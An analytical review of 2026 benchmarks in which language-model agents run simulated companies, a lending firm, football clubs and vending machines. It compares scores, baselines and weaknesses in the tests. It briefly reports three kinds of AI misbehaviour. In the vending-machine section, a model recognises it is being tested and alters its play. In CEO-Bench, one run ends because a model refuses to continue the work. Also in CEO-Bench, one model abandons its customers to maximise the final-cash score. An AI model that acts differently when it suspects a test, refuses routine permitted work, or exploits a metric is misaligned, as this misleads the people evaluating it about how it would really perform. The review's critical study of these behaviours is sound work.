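Allen and McDonald's latest reported runs date from December 2025. *BBB Benchmark*, the web page where they post results, still describes a recent regression by the latest models. There seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026, so evidence about those models has to come from other tasks.

Newer models are clearly better on written business cases. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 teaching cases, using a language model to mark the answers against the instructors' solutions. GPT-5.4 earned 87% of the available credit, about 23 percentage points more than GPT-4 Turbo, a model from two years earlier. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on only 48% of the questions, so its answers were often good but incomplete. A written case requires one analysis of the facts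 provided, whereas the player of Back Bay Battery has to keep funding an idea for years while the accounts make it look like a mistake.

A model's advice can also differ from its decisions. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked seven models to choose between opposing business strategies and found that they mostly favoured the long term over the short term, whatever the company's circumstances. GPT-5 was one of the seven, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, yet it stopped funding the new technology when it managed a research budget in the battery game. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the models' answers differed on whether to explore new business or exploit the old, which is the actual dilemma in the game. Still,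 a company that wants to know how a model would spend money should test it with a budget, even a simulated one.

Two other simulations from 2026 showed a similar reluctance. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), five small or older models moved money between business units, and every model got its lowest mark for matching the boldness of its plan to the situation. In *Frontier Autolab* (September 2026), language models ran companies through fifty years of technological change. The companies scored higher for recognising where technology was heading than for choosing where to commit in all 24 periods compared, by an average of 1.9 points. In 1996, for instance, one company kept a system for ranking by clicks as a research project, and its board cancelled the project in 1998. These scores are weak evidence, because the same model played the companies and judged them, but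 the pattern matches what GPT-5 did with the supercapacitor.

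## Running a simulated software start-up for 500 days

*CEO-Bench*, a simulation first published in June 2026 by Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University, has an agent run a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 simulated days. The agent can act as often as it likes, whereas the car game and the battery game ask for one batch of decisions a year. *CEO-Bench* also reports a rule-based baseline, which the studies of those two games do not. In the latest version of the results, the best of sixteen models turned $1 million into $12.6 million, while the baseline reached $15.8 million. Dai and colleagues use the same name for their unrelated test of moving money between business units.

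### How NovaMind makes and loses money

NovaMind sells subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash ever drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The simulation leaves out fundraising, so the agent can't ask investors for more money the way a real start-up would.

The simulation advances one week at a time. Before each week, the agent can take any number of actions with 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, rent computing capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with corporate customers. It uses the tools by writing and running short programs, which can also search a database of 19 tables. These hold records such as orders, subscriptions and support requests, which the agent can search much as an analyst would at a real software company.

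The company's customers come from 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Every customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept, which rises with the price. They subscribe if the product meets that minimum, check again when each monthly bill is due, and cancel if none of the company's plans meets it. The agent has to infer these minimums from who signs up, who leaves and what people complain about on a simulated social network.

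The minimums also rise during the game, because a competitor occasionally launches something better and all customers come to expect more. The size of each rise is partly random and partly depends on the agent, since the competitor can copy 20% to 50% of the general improvements NovaMind has built up. Improving the product for everyone therefore also raises the standard by which customers judge it. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder for the competitor to copy.

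Nearly all of this follows fixed equations. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the supplier and may reward an agent for promises the agent could never keep.

### An advertising push, from the first cost to the lost customers

The number of people who consider subscribing on a given day depends on this product:

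expected prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × state of the economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surges × (effect of advertising + referrals from existing customers)

Suppose NovaMind has 5,000 customers who each pay $25 a month, and the agent spends $100,000 on advertising in one week. (These numbers are invented, but the simulator works this way.) The money leaves the account immediately. The campaign brings in 2,000 new customers, and if they all stay, their payments will cover the advertising bill in two months, ignoring the cost of serving them.

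But the new customers also use the product. If total use exceeds the capacity NovaMind rents, the service becomes overloaded and outages become more likely. Quality then drops for all 7,000 customers. Hardly anyone leaves that day, because customers reconsider only when their bill is due, and the bills are spread over the month. The campaign therefore looks successful in the records for the first week or so. If 30% of the customers then cancel over the following month, NovaMind has 4,900 left, fewer than before the campaign.

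Unhappy customers and cancellations then lower the company's reputation, which multiplies everything else in the equation. If reputation falls by a fifth, the next $100,000 of advertising brings in 1,600 people instead of 2,000. An agent that responds to falling sales by advertising more will pay more for each customer and may overload the service again. It could have avoided this by renting more capacity before the campaign, but it would have had to pay for both the capacity and the advertising before any new revenue arrived.

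Losses of this size occurred in the actual runs. On day 231 of its best run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran a program to count renewals. The count showed that about 13,700 of the nearly 16,000 customers whose bills fell due in one week of the monthly cycle had cancelled.

### Sixteen models and one set of rules

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. The table ranks the models by the cash they had left after their best run.

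| Player | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | – | $15,756,000 | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,000 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,314,000 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,000 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,000 | 471 |
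| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | $60,000 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,000 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $38,000 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 | 401 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | $0 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | $0 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | $0 | 137 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 | 36 |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more money than they started with.

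Caution did not help much either. Claude Opus 4.7 kept writing in its notes that it should spend less, wait and protect its cash, but its best run still lost 93% of the money. A player who did nothing might have done better. That player would pay only for computing capacity and, if this cost less than about $1,270 a day, would beat the best run of Qwen 3.7 Max, which ranked fourth among the models. Claude Fable 5 calculated the cost at $1,330 a day when it had some 7,000 customers, so a company with none would presumably pay less. If it paid less than about $1,270, thirteen of the sixteen models did worse in their best runs than they would have done by leaving the company alone. The paper reports no baseline for an idle player, although one would cost little to run.

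The newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did much better than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with 34 times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7. In the battery game, by contrast, Allen and McDonald found a decline among the most advanced models of 2025. One of the many differences between the games is that NovaMind has no profitable old product for a cautious manager to protect.

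The score also allows a company to do well without keeping its customers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than the other leading models, then let their number fall to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through. Both companies ended with money in the bank but no business. That approach is sensible if only the final cash counts, but few owners would want it from a chief executive. Allen and McDonald addressed this problem by giving credit for sales of the new product in the final year. A similar credit here would favour Claude Fable 5, which still had paying customers in the last week.

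### What the better runs had in common

To find out why some runs went better, Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 on three habits.

Each week, the agents had to forecast how much cash they would have in four weeks. Over the first four weeks, the two stronger models' forecasts were much more accurate. Few simulations measure how well a player forecasts as well as how well it manages. The forecasting measure has a weakness, though, because it takes the error as a percentage of the cash balance, and a balance that barely moves is easy to predict. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 had $12.59 million and its central forecast for the end of the game was $12.60 million. It ended with $12.63 million, so its forecast was off by 0.2%, while predicting no change would have been off by 0.3%. Balances move more in the early weeks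 that the comparison covers, but even then an agent that spends little can forecast its balance more easily.

The stronger models also learned where to advertise. How well each of the five advertising channels works depends on the customer group, and the agent can learn this only from its own sales records. Picking at random would put 20% of the money for a group into its best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than that, while the three weaker models put in a smaller one.

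Finally, the stronger models planned for different outcomes. They wrote themselves notes of the form "if this happens, do that". The researchers measured this by counting how often the word "if" appeared, which is crude, since an agent can write "if" often without having a plan. The notes also mattered more in this test than they might elsewhere. At the start of every simulated week, the researchers' software erased the record of the agent's actions and left only its instructions and a notes file, so an agent that kept poor notes lost track of its strategy.

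All three weaker models went bankrupt in every run, so these comparisons separate the best players from the worst. We can't use them to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had one very good run and two bankruptcies.

The share of development money spent on improvements for particular customer groups fits the whole range of results better. It was 88% for Claude Fable 5, 51% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19% for GLM 5.1 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which is also the order in which they finished. In the rule-based baseline, it was 97%. Much of the score may therefore depend on discovering one feature of the simulator, that the competitor copies targeted improvements less. Real companies often benefit from concentrating on a niche too, but the size of that benefit varies, whereas here the designers set it.

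### Weaker competitors, other software and a shorter game

Chen and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the competitor by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play against weaker competitors or none at all. In some runs the competitor copied a fixed 10%, 20% or 30% of the agent's improvements, and in another it only followed a preset schedule. Weaker competition generally led to better results, and removing the competitor made the game much easier.

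The researchers conclude that the changing market is an important reason the task is hard, and that competitor strength is useful for adjusting the difficulty. Both conclusions seem right, but adjustable difficulty also makes the dollar figures hard to interpret. With a weaker competitor, more models would presumably have made a profit, and the headline result would have been more favourable to AI. To learn whether a model could run a real start-up, readers would need to know which setting is closest to a real market.

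The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple one for most of their runs because two existing open-source harnesses had not handled such long games reliably in early trials. They then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding assistants that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and ended with less money than with the simple harness. The researchers suspect that the assistants' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this, but they could not inspect everything inside either product.

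A score in this test therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The harness's effect may come from something as simple as an instruction to finish the task quickly, which suits fixing a bug but not managing a company, where the accounts ought to be checked again. A low score can't show the limit of what a model could do, since a better harness might raise it. The same caution applies to the other company simulations, most of which tried only one harness.

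In the last test, Chen and colleagues cut the game to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash in that time. No model finished with more than $1 million. The researchers infer that today's models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

That inference needs evidence that a profit was possible in 50 days. The rule-based baseline doesn't begin advertising until day 20, and customers pay monthly, so a company following it would have collected few payments by day 50. In one early run, GPT-5.5 fell to about $430,000 by day 30 and later grew to $21.3 million, so a loss in the first weeks can be part of a very good plan. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, a technology news report on an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-5.5 did make a profit in the 50-day game. But without a baseline for the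 short game, it is hard to tell how badly the other models played.

### Where the baseline's rules came from

The winning rules are short. NovaMind offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one customer group, $750 a day on advertising to that group from day 20, and $200 a day on general development. Support spending grows with the number of customers, and each week the company moves towards the cheapest capacity level at which recent use would take up no more than 80%. If cash falls to $100,000, the company stops all optional spending. It does no market research, negotiates with nobody and ignores social media.

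These rules never changed, yet they earned more than every model in the latest results, including the models that revised their strategies. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that success in the test requires an agent to keep revising its strategy as conditions change.

The rules had several advantages over the models, however. Chen and colleagues tried every combination of two price lists, two choices of customer group, three levels of spending and two cash limits. They played each of the 24 combinations through the whole game and reported the best. The models had three attempts each, and nothing suggests they could learn from one attempt to the next. The researchers had also built the simulator, so they had a good idea of which options were worth trying. The rules also always advertise in the channel that the simulator's own table lists as best for the chosen group. The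 models had to discover this from noisy sales records, and the researchers treat their success at it as a mark of skill.

The $15.8 million depended on the skill of the people who searched for the rules and on information that the models lacked, so it doesn't show what a player can earn without skill. A fairer baseline would choose its advertising channel at random or from its own sales records, and the researchers would pick its settings in one set of simulated markets and test it in another. Publishing the results of all 24 combinations would also help show how much the search mattered. If most of them made several million dollars, an ordinary simple plan could beat nearly every model, but if only the winner did well, its result would be due mostly to the search.

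The baseline shows that a simple plan could make a large profit in this market, so the models that went bankrupt weren't facing an impossible task.

The maximum a player could reach above $15.8 million is much less clear. Chen and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about $2.2 billion. They first assume that NovaMind wins every available customer in all 26 groups at the highest price each group would accept, and keeps them throughout. Subscriptions then bring in $6,690 million and costs come to $2,165 million. Adding the initial $1 million gives $4,526 million, which they multiply by 0.49 to allow for slow sales, failed negotiations and customers who leave over unresolved problems.

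They present this as a rough estimate of the room for improvement rather than a strategy anyone could carry out. The plan starts all ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million. With only $1 million, NovaMind would be bankrupt before it had a single customer. A real player would have to build up to that spending, and how much money they would have left by day 500 is unknown. The best model reached 0.6% of the estimated ceiling, but that figure is a poor measure of how well it played.

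### Three runs in one market

Every run used the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its chance events. The simulator draws different kinds of events separately, so the order in which market research uncovers new customer groups, for example, doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Differences between models are therefore less likely to come from luck in the market. But all the results, including those of the 24 sets of rules, describe one version of that market, and a strategy that suits it might fail in another. *YC-Bench*, a similar start-up simulation by Muyu He and colleagues, uses three seeds for each of its twelve models.

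Ranking the models by their best run hides how unreliable they are. A model with a one-in-three chance of making a fortune in each run, and that otherwise goes bankrupt, has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of at least one success in three runs, so it will usually look successful. GPT-5.6 Sol made a fortune in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. It ranks second by best run, but its median result is a bankruptcy. A board choosing a chief executive would care about that because it gets only one run.

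Survival rates are uncertain for the same reason. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt in their three runs each, but a model that goes bankrupt in half of all runs would still survive three in a row one time in eight.

The changes between versions of the study are a bigger reason for doubt. The Decoder reported much higher figures for the leading models than the latest version does.

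| Player | Best run, earlier version | Best run, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

Three models beat the rules in the earlier version, but none does in the latest one. The earlier results for Claude Fable 5 had known problems. One run stopped because the model refused to continue, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two. These problems can't explain why GPT-5.5's best result fell from $21.3 million to $33,000.

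The account of the latest results doesn't explain the drop. The researchers may have rerun the models under the same conditions, in which case the results vary so much that three runs are far too few to support any ranking. They may instead have changed the harness or the instructions, which would affect the models but not the rules. Or they may have changed the simulator without rerunning the rule-based baseline, which would make the comparison invalid. The latest version is also inconsistent, so it matters which part is quoted. Its abstract and introduction still describe older results, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the only models to make money and both beat the rules, but its results table puts every model below the rules.

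More runs would settle much of this, and they wouldn't cost much. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so twenty runs would cost about $5,300. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models, which would also be worth testing. A model would need to earn only about a quarter more than Claude Fable 5's best run to pass the baseline.

### The missing human players

Chen and colleagues write that the agent faces the same challenges as a human running the company, but they report no human results. The low scores therefore can't show that AI is worse than people at running a start-up. Human players might also go bankrupt in half their runs, or might notice within a few simulated months that one customer group is worth more than the rest and make $50 million.

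Finding suitable people would be harder than for the battery game, because NovaMind's manager has to write programs and search databases. Many experienced executives can't do either and rely on staff who can. The fairest human baseline might be a small team with a founder or manager in charge and an analyst to handle the data. The game lasts about 71 weeks, so a team that spent half an hour on each week would need roughly 36 hours, compared with the hour or two the MBA students spent on the battery game. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but ten paid teams would be enough to show whether the models' results are poor, ordinary or good.

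Beating such teams would still not show that an agent can do everything founders do. The simulation reduces the product to a single number for quality, because the researchers found no reliable way to judge ideas for new features. An agent can discover a customer group and improve the product for it, but it can't come up with a different product to sell. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead has models think of their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers.

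## Simulations of a decade or more, and of conflicting advice

Two other tests from 2026 last much longer than the 500 days of *CEO-Bench*. One makes an agent finance chief of a lending company for eleven simulated years, and another gives it a football club for twenty seasons. A third, by Dai and colleagues, is shorter but adds advisers who disagree. Models made costly mistakes in all three. They may struggle with a long horizon, forget what happened earlier, or see the results of their decisions and carry on regardless. Anyone who wants to use such an agent needs to know the cause, because better notes would help an agent that forgets but not one that ignores them.

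### Eleven years as finance chief

In EnterpriseArena, the simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the agent looks after the money of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month it can bring the accounts up to date, ask investors or lenders for new capital, or pass. It can also consult forecasts and market data. New money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of 0. An agent that lasts all 132 months scores

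5 × revenue in the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

The economy is favorable at first and worsens around months 40 to 60, when most failures happened. In March 2026 the researchers published results for eleven models and reported that 16% of runs survived. That figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half its runs, because the other ten models average exactly 16%. A revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models in four harnesses, and 15.4% of those runs survived.

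Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, did best of the first eleven. It survived four runs out of five and averaged $78.8 million, while a much larger model from the same family survived one run in five. GPT-5.4 survived none of its runs. It examined the company at the start, then took no action 99% of the time until the money ran out.

Two finance professionals, with at least eight and fourteen years of experience, played the same game. Both survived, and they averaged $152.2 million. They built up cash early and requested it in large amounts. On average, each made about three successful requests of nearly $70 million, compared with about four of $24 million for Qwen3.5-9B. The spread in the reported figures implies that one borrowed nothing and the other about $152 million, so more than one financing plan works.

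The human lead is less impressive than it looks. The two experts who checked the simulator's finances had the same lengths of experience as the human players, so they were probably the same people, and their check included a complete eleven-year trajectory. Anyone who had seen one would know to save for the slump. The score also makes no deduction for debt or for shares sold to new investors. The professionals raised $207 million on average and finished with $137 million in cash, which made up nine tenths of their score. The results include no rule-based baseline, such as requesting as much money as possible every few months, to show how much of the score comes from fundraising alone.

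Because requests can be refused and payments are slow, an agent has to start asking for money very early. Suppose it makes one request a month, each with the same chance of success, and wants to be 95% sure that at least one succeeds. Qwen3.5-9B's requests succeeded 24% of the time, so it would need eleven (1 − 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.95). The eleventh goes out ten months after the first, and the money may take another six months to arrive, so the company needs sixteen months of cash when it starts asking. At the professionals' success rate of 75%, three requests and eight months of cash are enough.

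### A procedure learned from failed runs

In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran EnterpriseArena with four models and 50 test runs per setting. They gave some agents a kind of flowchart whose links carried notes on when to take the next step and what to avoid. Before each decision, the model read the part of the chart near its current step and wrote itself advice, which it could ignore. With the flowchart, survival rose from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 26% to 40% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 6% is far below the same model's 50% in the original study, so either that study's handful of runs was too few or the two set-ups differ.

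The agents that survived had asked for money while conditions were still good. Without the chart, Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 19 tool calls a month, many of them repeated checks of its cash and the market, and raised no money.

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues started with an almost empty chart and had a model revise it after comparing failed runs with successful ones. Under the first revision, the agent had to check its cash, forecast how long the cash would last and only then decide on financing. Survival rose from 0% to 45% in the 20 runs used to judge the revisions. Adding a step in which the agent reread its own notes raised survival to 80%. In 20 new runs, 17 companies survived with the final chart, compared with none without it.

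The game was just as long with the chart, so 132 months are not in themselves too many for these models. Rereading notes helped, which suggests that memory was part of the problem. But the biggest gain came from a lesson about timing that an agent can hardly learn in a single run, because by the time the first slump makes the need for more cash clear, it is too late to raise it. The chart drew on many runs, and the practice and test runs seem to share the same schedule of crises, so an agent using the chart had some of the same advantage as professionals who had already seen how the eleven years unfold.

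### Twenty seasons at a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one club to run for twenty years in a league of sixteen, where scripts run the other fifteen. Every club picks its first squad on the same budget. The agent then trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and young players, and chooses the team, with 340 to 400 decision points in all. A board judges results and finances and can dismiss the agent. The agent can restart up to three times after a dismissal or insolvency, but each restart cuts its score by a fifth.

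Nobody sees a player's true ability. Scouts estimate it, and each scout has a permanent bias. Selling clubs keep their minimum price secret and raise it after a rejected bid. The game also clears the conversation at every decision point. The agent can look up past facts, but it keeps its plans only if it writes them in a notebook.

For a club that completes the game and has made progress, the score is

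18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is honours points, with 100 for each league title. V is the rise in the club's net worth after inflation and M is the value of its squad, both in millions and based on the last three seasons. Because of the logarithms, each further success of the same kind adds less. A first title adds 17.7 points and a sixth adds about 3.

The table gives averages over three runs for models and scripts, and single runs for people.

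| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can read the hidden information | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best of 15 models) | 90.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 |
| Best human | 74.6 |
| Second-best human | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weakest model) | 36.9 |
| Rule-based baseline | 17.1 |
| Other four humans | –3.8 to 5.4 |
| Doing nothing | –0.9 |

The six people had never played before, and the board dismissed four of them for good. Wang and colleagues call all six untrained, so the models' lead over them is weak evidence about how the models compare with executives. The rule-based baseline is also much weaker than the one in *CEO-Bench*, which was the best of 24 sets of rules. The top row shows that fixed rules can do very well in this game with the right information.

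That script buys every player with a single offer. The median model needed 30 offers for each signing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73. Wang and colleagues conclude that no model learned the market's prices, even after hundreds of rejections. This goes a little far, because each rejection raises the price, and an average for the whole run can't show whether bids got closer with practice. Claude Fable 5 largely avoided the problem by making only about one offer every two seasons. It needed nine offers per signing, so it bought roughly one player in twenty years. An agent could evidently come close to the best score without learning the prices.

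How the models used their notebooks doesn't explain the ranking either. GPT-5.6 Sol added to its notes and deleted very little, so current facts got lost among old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote almost all of its notes each season and lost its plans. Wang and colleagues treat both patterns as failures of memory, but GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with 86.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its notes about as much as the typical model and came last.

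The long horizon changed how the models ranked. In one of the three simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five years and after ten, then finished twelfth. Part of the difference between models was how they planned for the end of the game. In the last four seasons, Claude Fable 5 cut its investments in facilities and youth from 2.4 to 0.8 a season, which makes sense when they have little time left to produce returns. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased these investments from 2.4 to 3.3 a season.

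Wang and colleagues also put all fifteen models and the rule-based baseline into one league. Claude Fable 5 won again, with 76.3 points, but ten different models won the title at least once, and the reigning champion kept it in only two of nineteen seasons. Against scripted clubs, the four best runs each ended with a long streak of titles. An early lead is much harder to keep against rivals that respond, and most company simulations don't include such rivals.

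### Four advisers who disagree

In the test by Dai and colleagues, the agent decides how much of a company's budget to move between business units. The chiefs of finance, technology, operations and marketing each have private information and recommend different things. The 13 scenarios involve seven invented companies, and the agent's earlier decisions affect later rounds.

A fixed program, with no AI judge, scores each plan on four things: whether it weighs the advisers' views against one another, whether the size of the shift suits the company's condition, whether it fits what happened in earlier rounds, and whether it stays within limits such as the maximum share for a unit. Gemma 4 27B scored highest, with 73.9 out of 100 to GPT-OSS-20B's 71.9. On a plain average of the four scores, GPT-OSS-20B would have won by a fraction of a point, so the ranking depends on how the program combines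 them. There is no human baseline, and each model played each scenario only once.

One scenario shows what the researchers mean by leaning on a single adviser. A company has a fast-growing unit but only eight months of cash. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25% of the budget before the opportunity closes. The finance chief warns that a large shift could cause trouble with lenders, and the technology chief says the unit can't absorb more than six percentage points until it has better infrastructure.

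| Model | Budget moved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 |
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | 82 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 |
| Nemotron 9B | 6% | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku more or less adopted the marketing chief's plan. But the two top scorers also moved about twice as much money as the technology chief thought the unit could absorb, unless some of it went elsewhere. The two models that stayed near that limit lost marks for timidity. So whether a model relied too much on one adviser depends partly on which adviser the designers thought was right. The advisers also can't argue back, because one model works through all their viewpoints and makes the decision in a single pass.

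Dai and colleagues call the other failure "historical amnesia". A model treats each round as a fresh problem, for instance by putting money into a unit and taking it out again in the next round. The program flagged 10 of the 65 plans for conflicting with earlier rounds and 21 for being too timid. The models had the full history each time but failed to use it.

Sticking to earlier decisions can be just as bad. In another scenario, a unit that had received extra money in earlier rounds lost 35% of its market. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the budget, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential, and scored 35. Nemotron 9B, which had the lowest mark for consistency with earlier rounds, moved 19% and scored 82.

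### Length, memory or learning

*YC-Bench* gives the best evidence that memory matters. Its agents run a start-up for one simulated year and see only their last 20 turns, plus a page of their own notes. Use of the notes was the strongest predictor of success among the twelve models. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful, rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average.

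But taking notes wasn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took them more often than GLM-5, yet it finished with an average of $103,000, compared with $1.21 million for GLM-5. Showing the agents more of their past didn't reliably help either. The researchers tested four models with longer histories. Three did best with 30 turns and got worse beyond that, while GPT-5.4 did best with 20. About a third of the clients in this game hide how much work a job involves, and failing to spot them caused 47% of bankruptcies. An agent could look up its record with every client at any time, so it didn't have to remember which ones had caused problems.

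*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026), a different football simulation that changes one condition at a time, provides some of the evidence that length isn't the main cause. GPT-5.6 earned 58 league points in a season when it coached the team and bought players. When it also had to handle sales and budgets, it earned 47 and skipped 58% of its decisions, up from 1%, including routine match-day decisions it had previously handled well. The season was no longer, so the wider job must have caused the change. Shortening the task doesn't guarantee success either, since no model made a profit in the 50-day version of *CEO-Bench*.

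Zang's longest experiment gives more reason to think that agents get worse over long runs. A DeepSeek model in the Claude Code harness earned 85 points in its third season but only 47 in its sixth, as its squad shrank. But the agent had no memory between decisions, so forgetting could explain the decline just as well as the length of the run. In a separate one-season comparison, an agent did no better when it kept its session history.

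Not learning from feedback fits more of the failures, but some models drew the right lesson and then ignored it. In *YC-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time and accepted four on the next turn. In the shared football league, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, made a similar note in year 19, and finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. A longer memory would not have helped either model. A simple experiment could measure how much ignoring their own rules lowers agents' scores. Each agent would write its own rules, the harness would block any action that breaks them, and researchers would compare scores with and without the blocking.

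## From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put language models in charge of simulated and real businesses. In its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, the best model now turns $500 into more than $16,000 in a year. The company has also let agents run a shop in San Francisco and vending machines in offices, but those results are much harder to interpret.

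### A year with one machine

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 has $500, one vending machine and 365 simulated days. It looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent misses this payment more than ten days in a row.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or by switching an attractive offer for a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain hard, and even a reliable one can go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

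The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good agent stops reordering in time to sell what is left. Few of the agent's decisions are strategic, meaning large and hard to undo. A bad order of crisps, for example, is a small mistake with short-lived effects. The test mainly measures whether an agent can bargain well and keep a simple business in order for a long time.

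Bargaining matters a great deal because customers buy less when prices rise. In the first version of the test, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each product has a hidden reference price, a normal sales volume and a rate at which sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at $2.00, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 2%. An agent that buys the cans for $1.00 each makes the most profit, $10 a day, by charging $2.00. An agent that pays $1.40 does best at $2.20, where it sells eight cans and makes $6.40. Paying 40% more per can cuts its profit by 36%, even though it sets the ideal price.

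### Scores up to November 2026

The table shows a selection of recent results, each an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 24 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September 2026 |
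| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 24 September 2026 |

The November figures come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, and the September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, seems to have no published score.

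Andon Labs estimates that the record has risen by about $822 a month. But a company's newest model isn't always its best. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. Small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another, since Claude Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs put the fees for one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from nearly $1,100 in the table to about $400.

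Contamination may have lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score. 新智元 reports that the model recognised it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a reference price and a hidden sensitivity to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things. Still, a model that knows about a test may try to guess what the examiner wants, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would run a business.

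### The $63,000 that nobody earned

How much could a good player make? Andon Labs estimated about $63,000, by assuming a profit of roughly $206 a day for 302 days:

$206 × 302 ≈ $62,200

The initial $500 brings this to nearly $63,000. The other 63 days presumably give the player time to find good products and suppliers.

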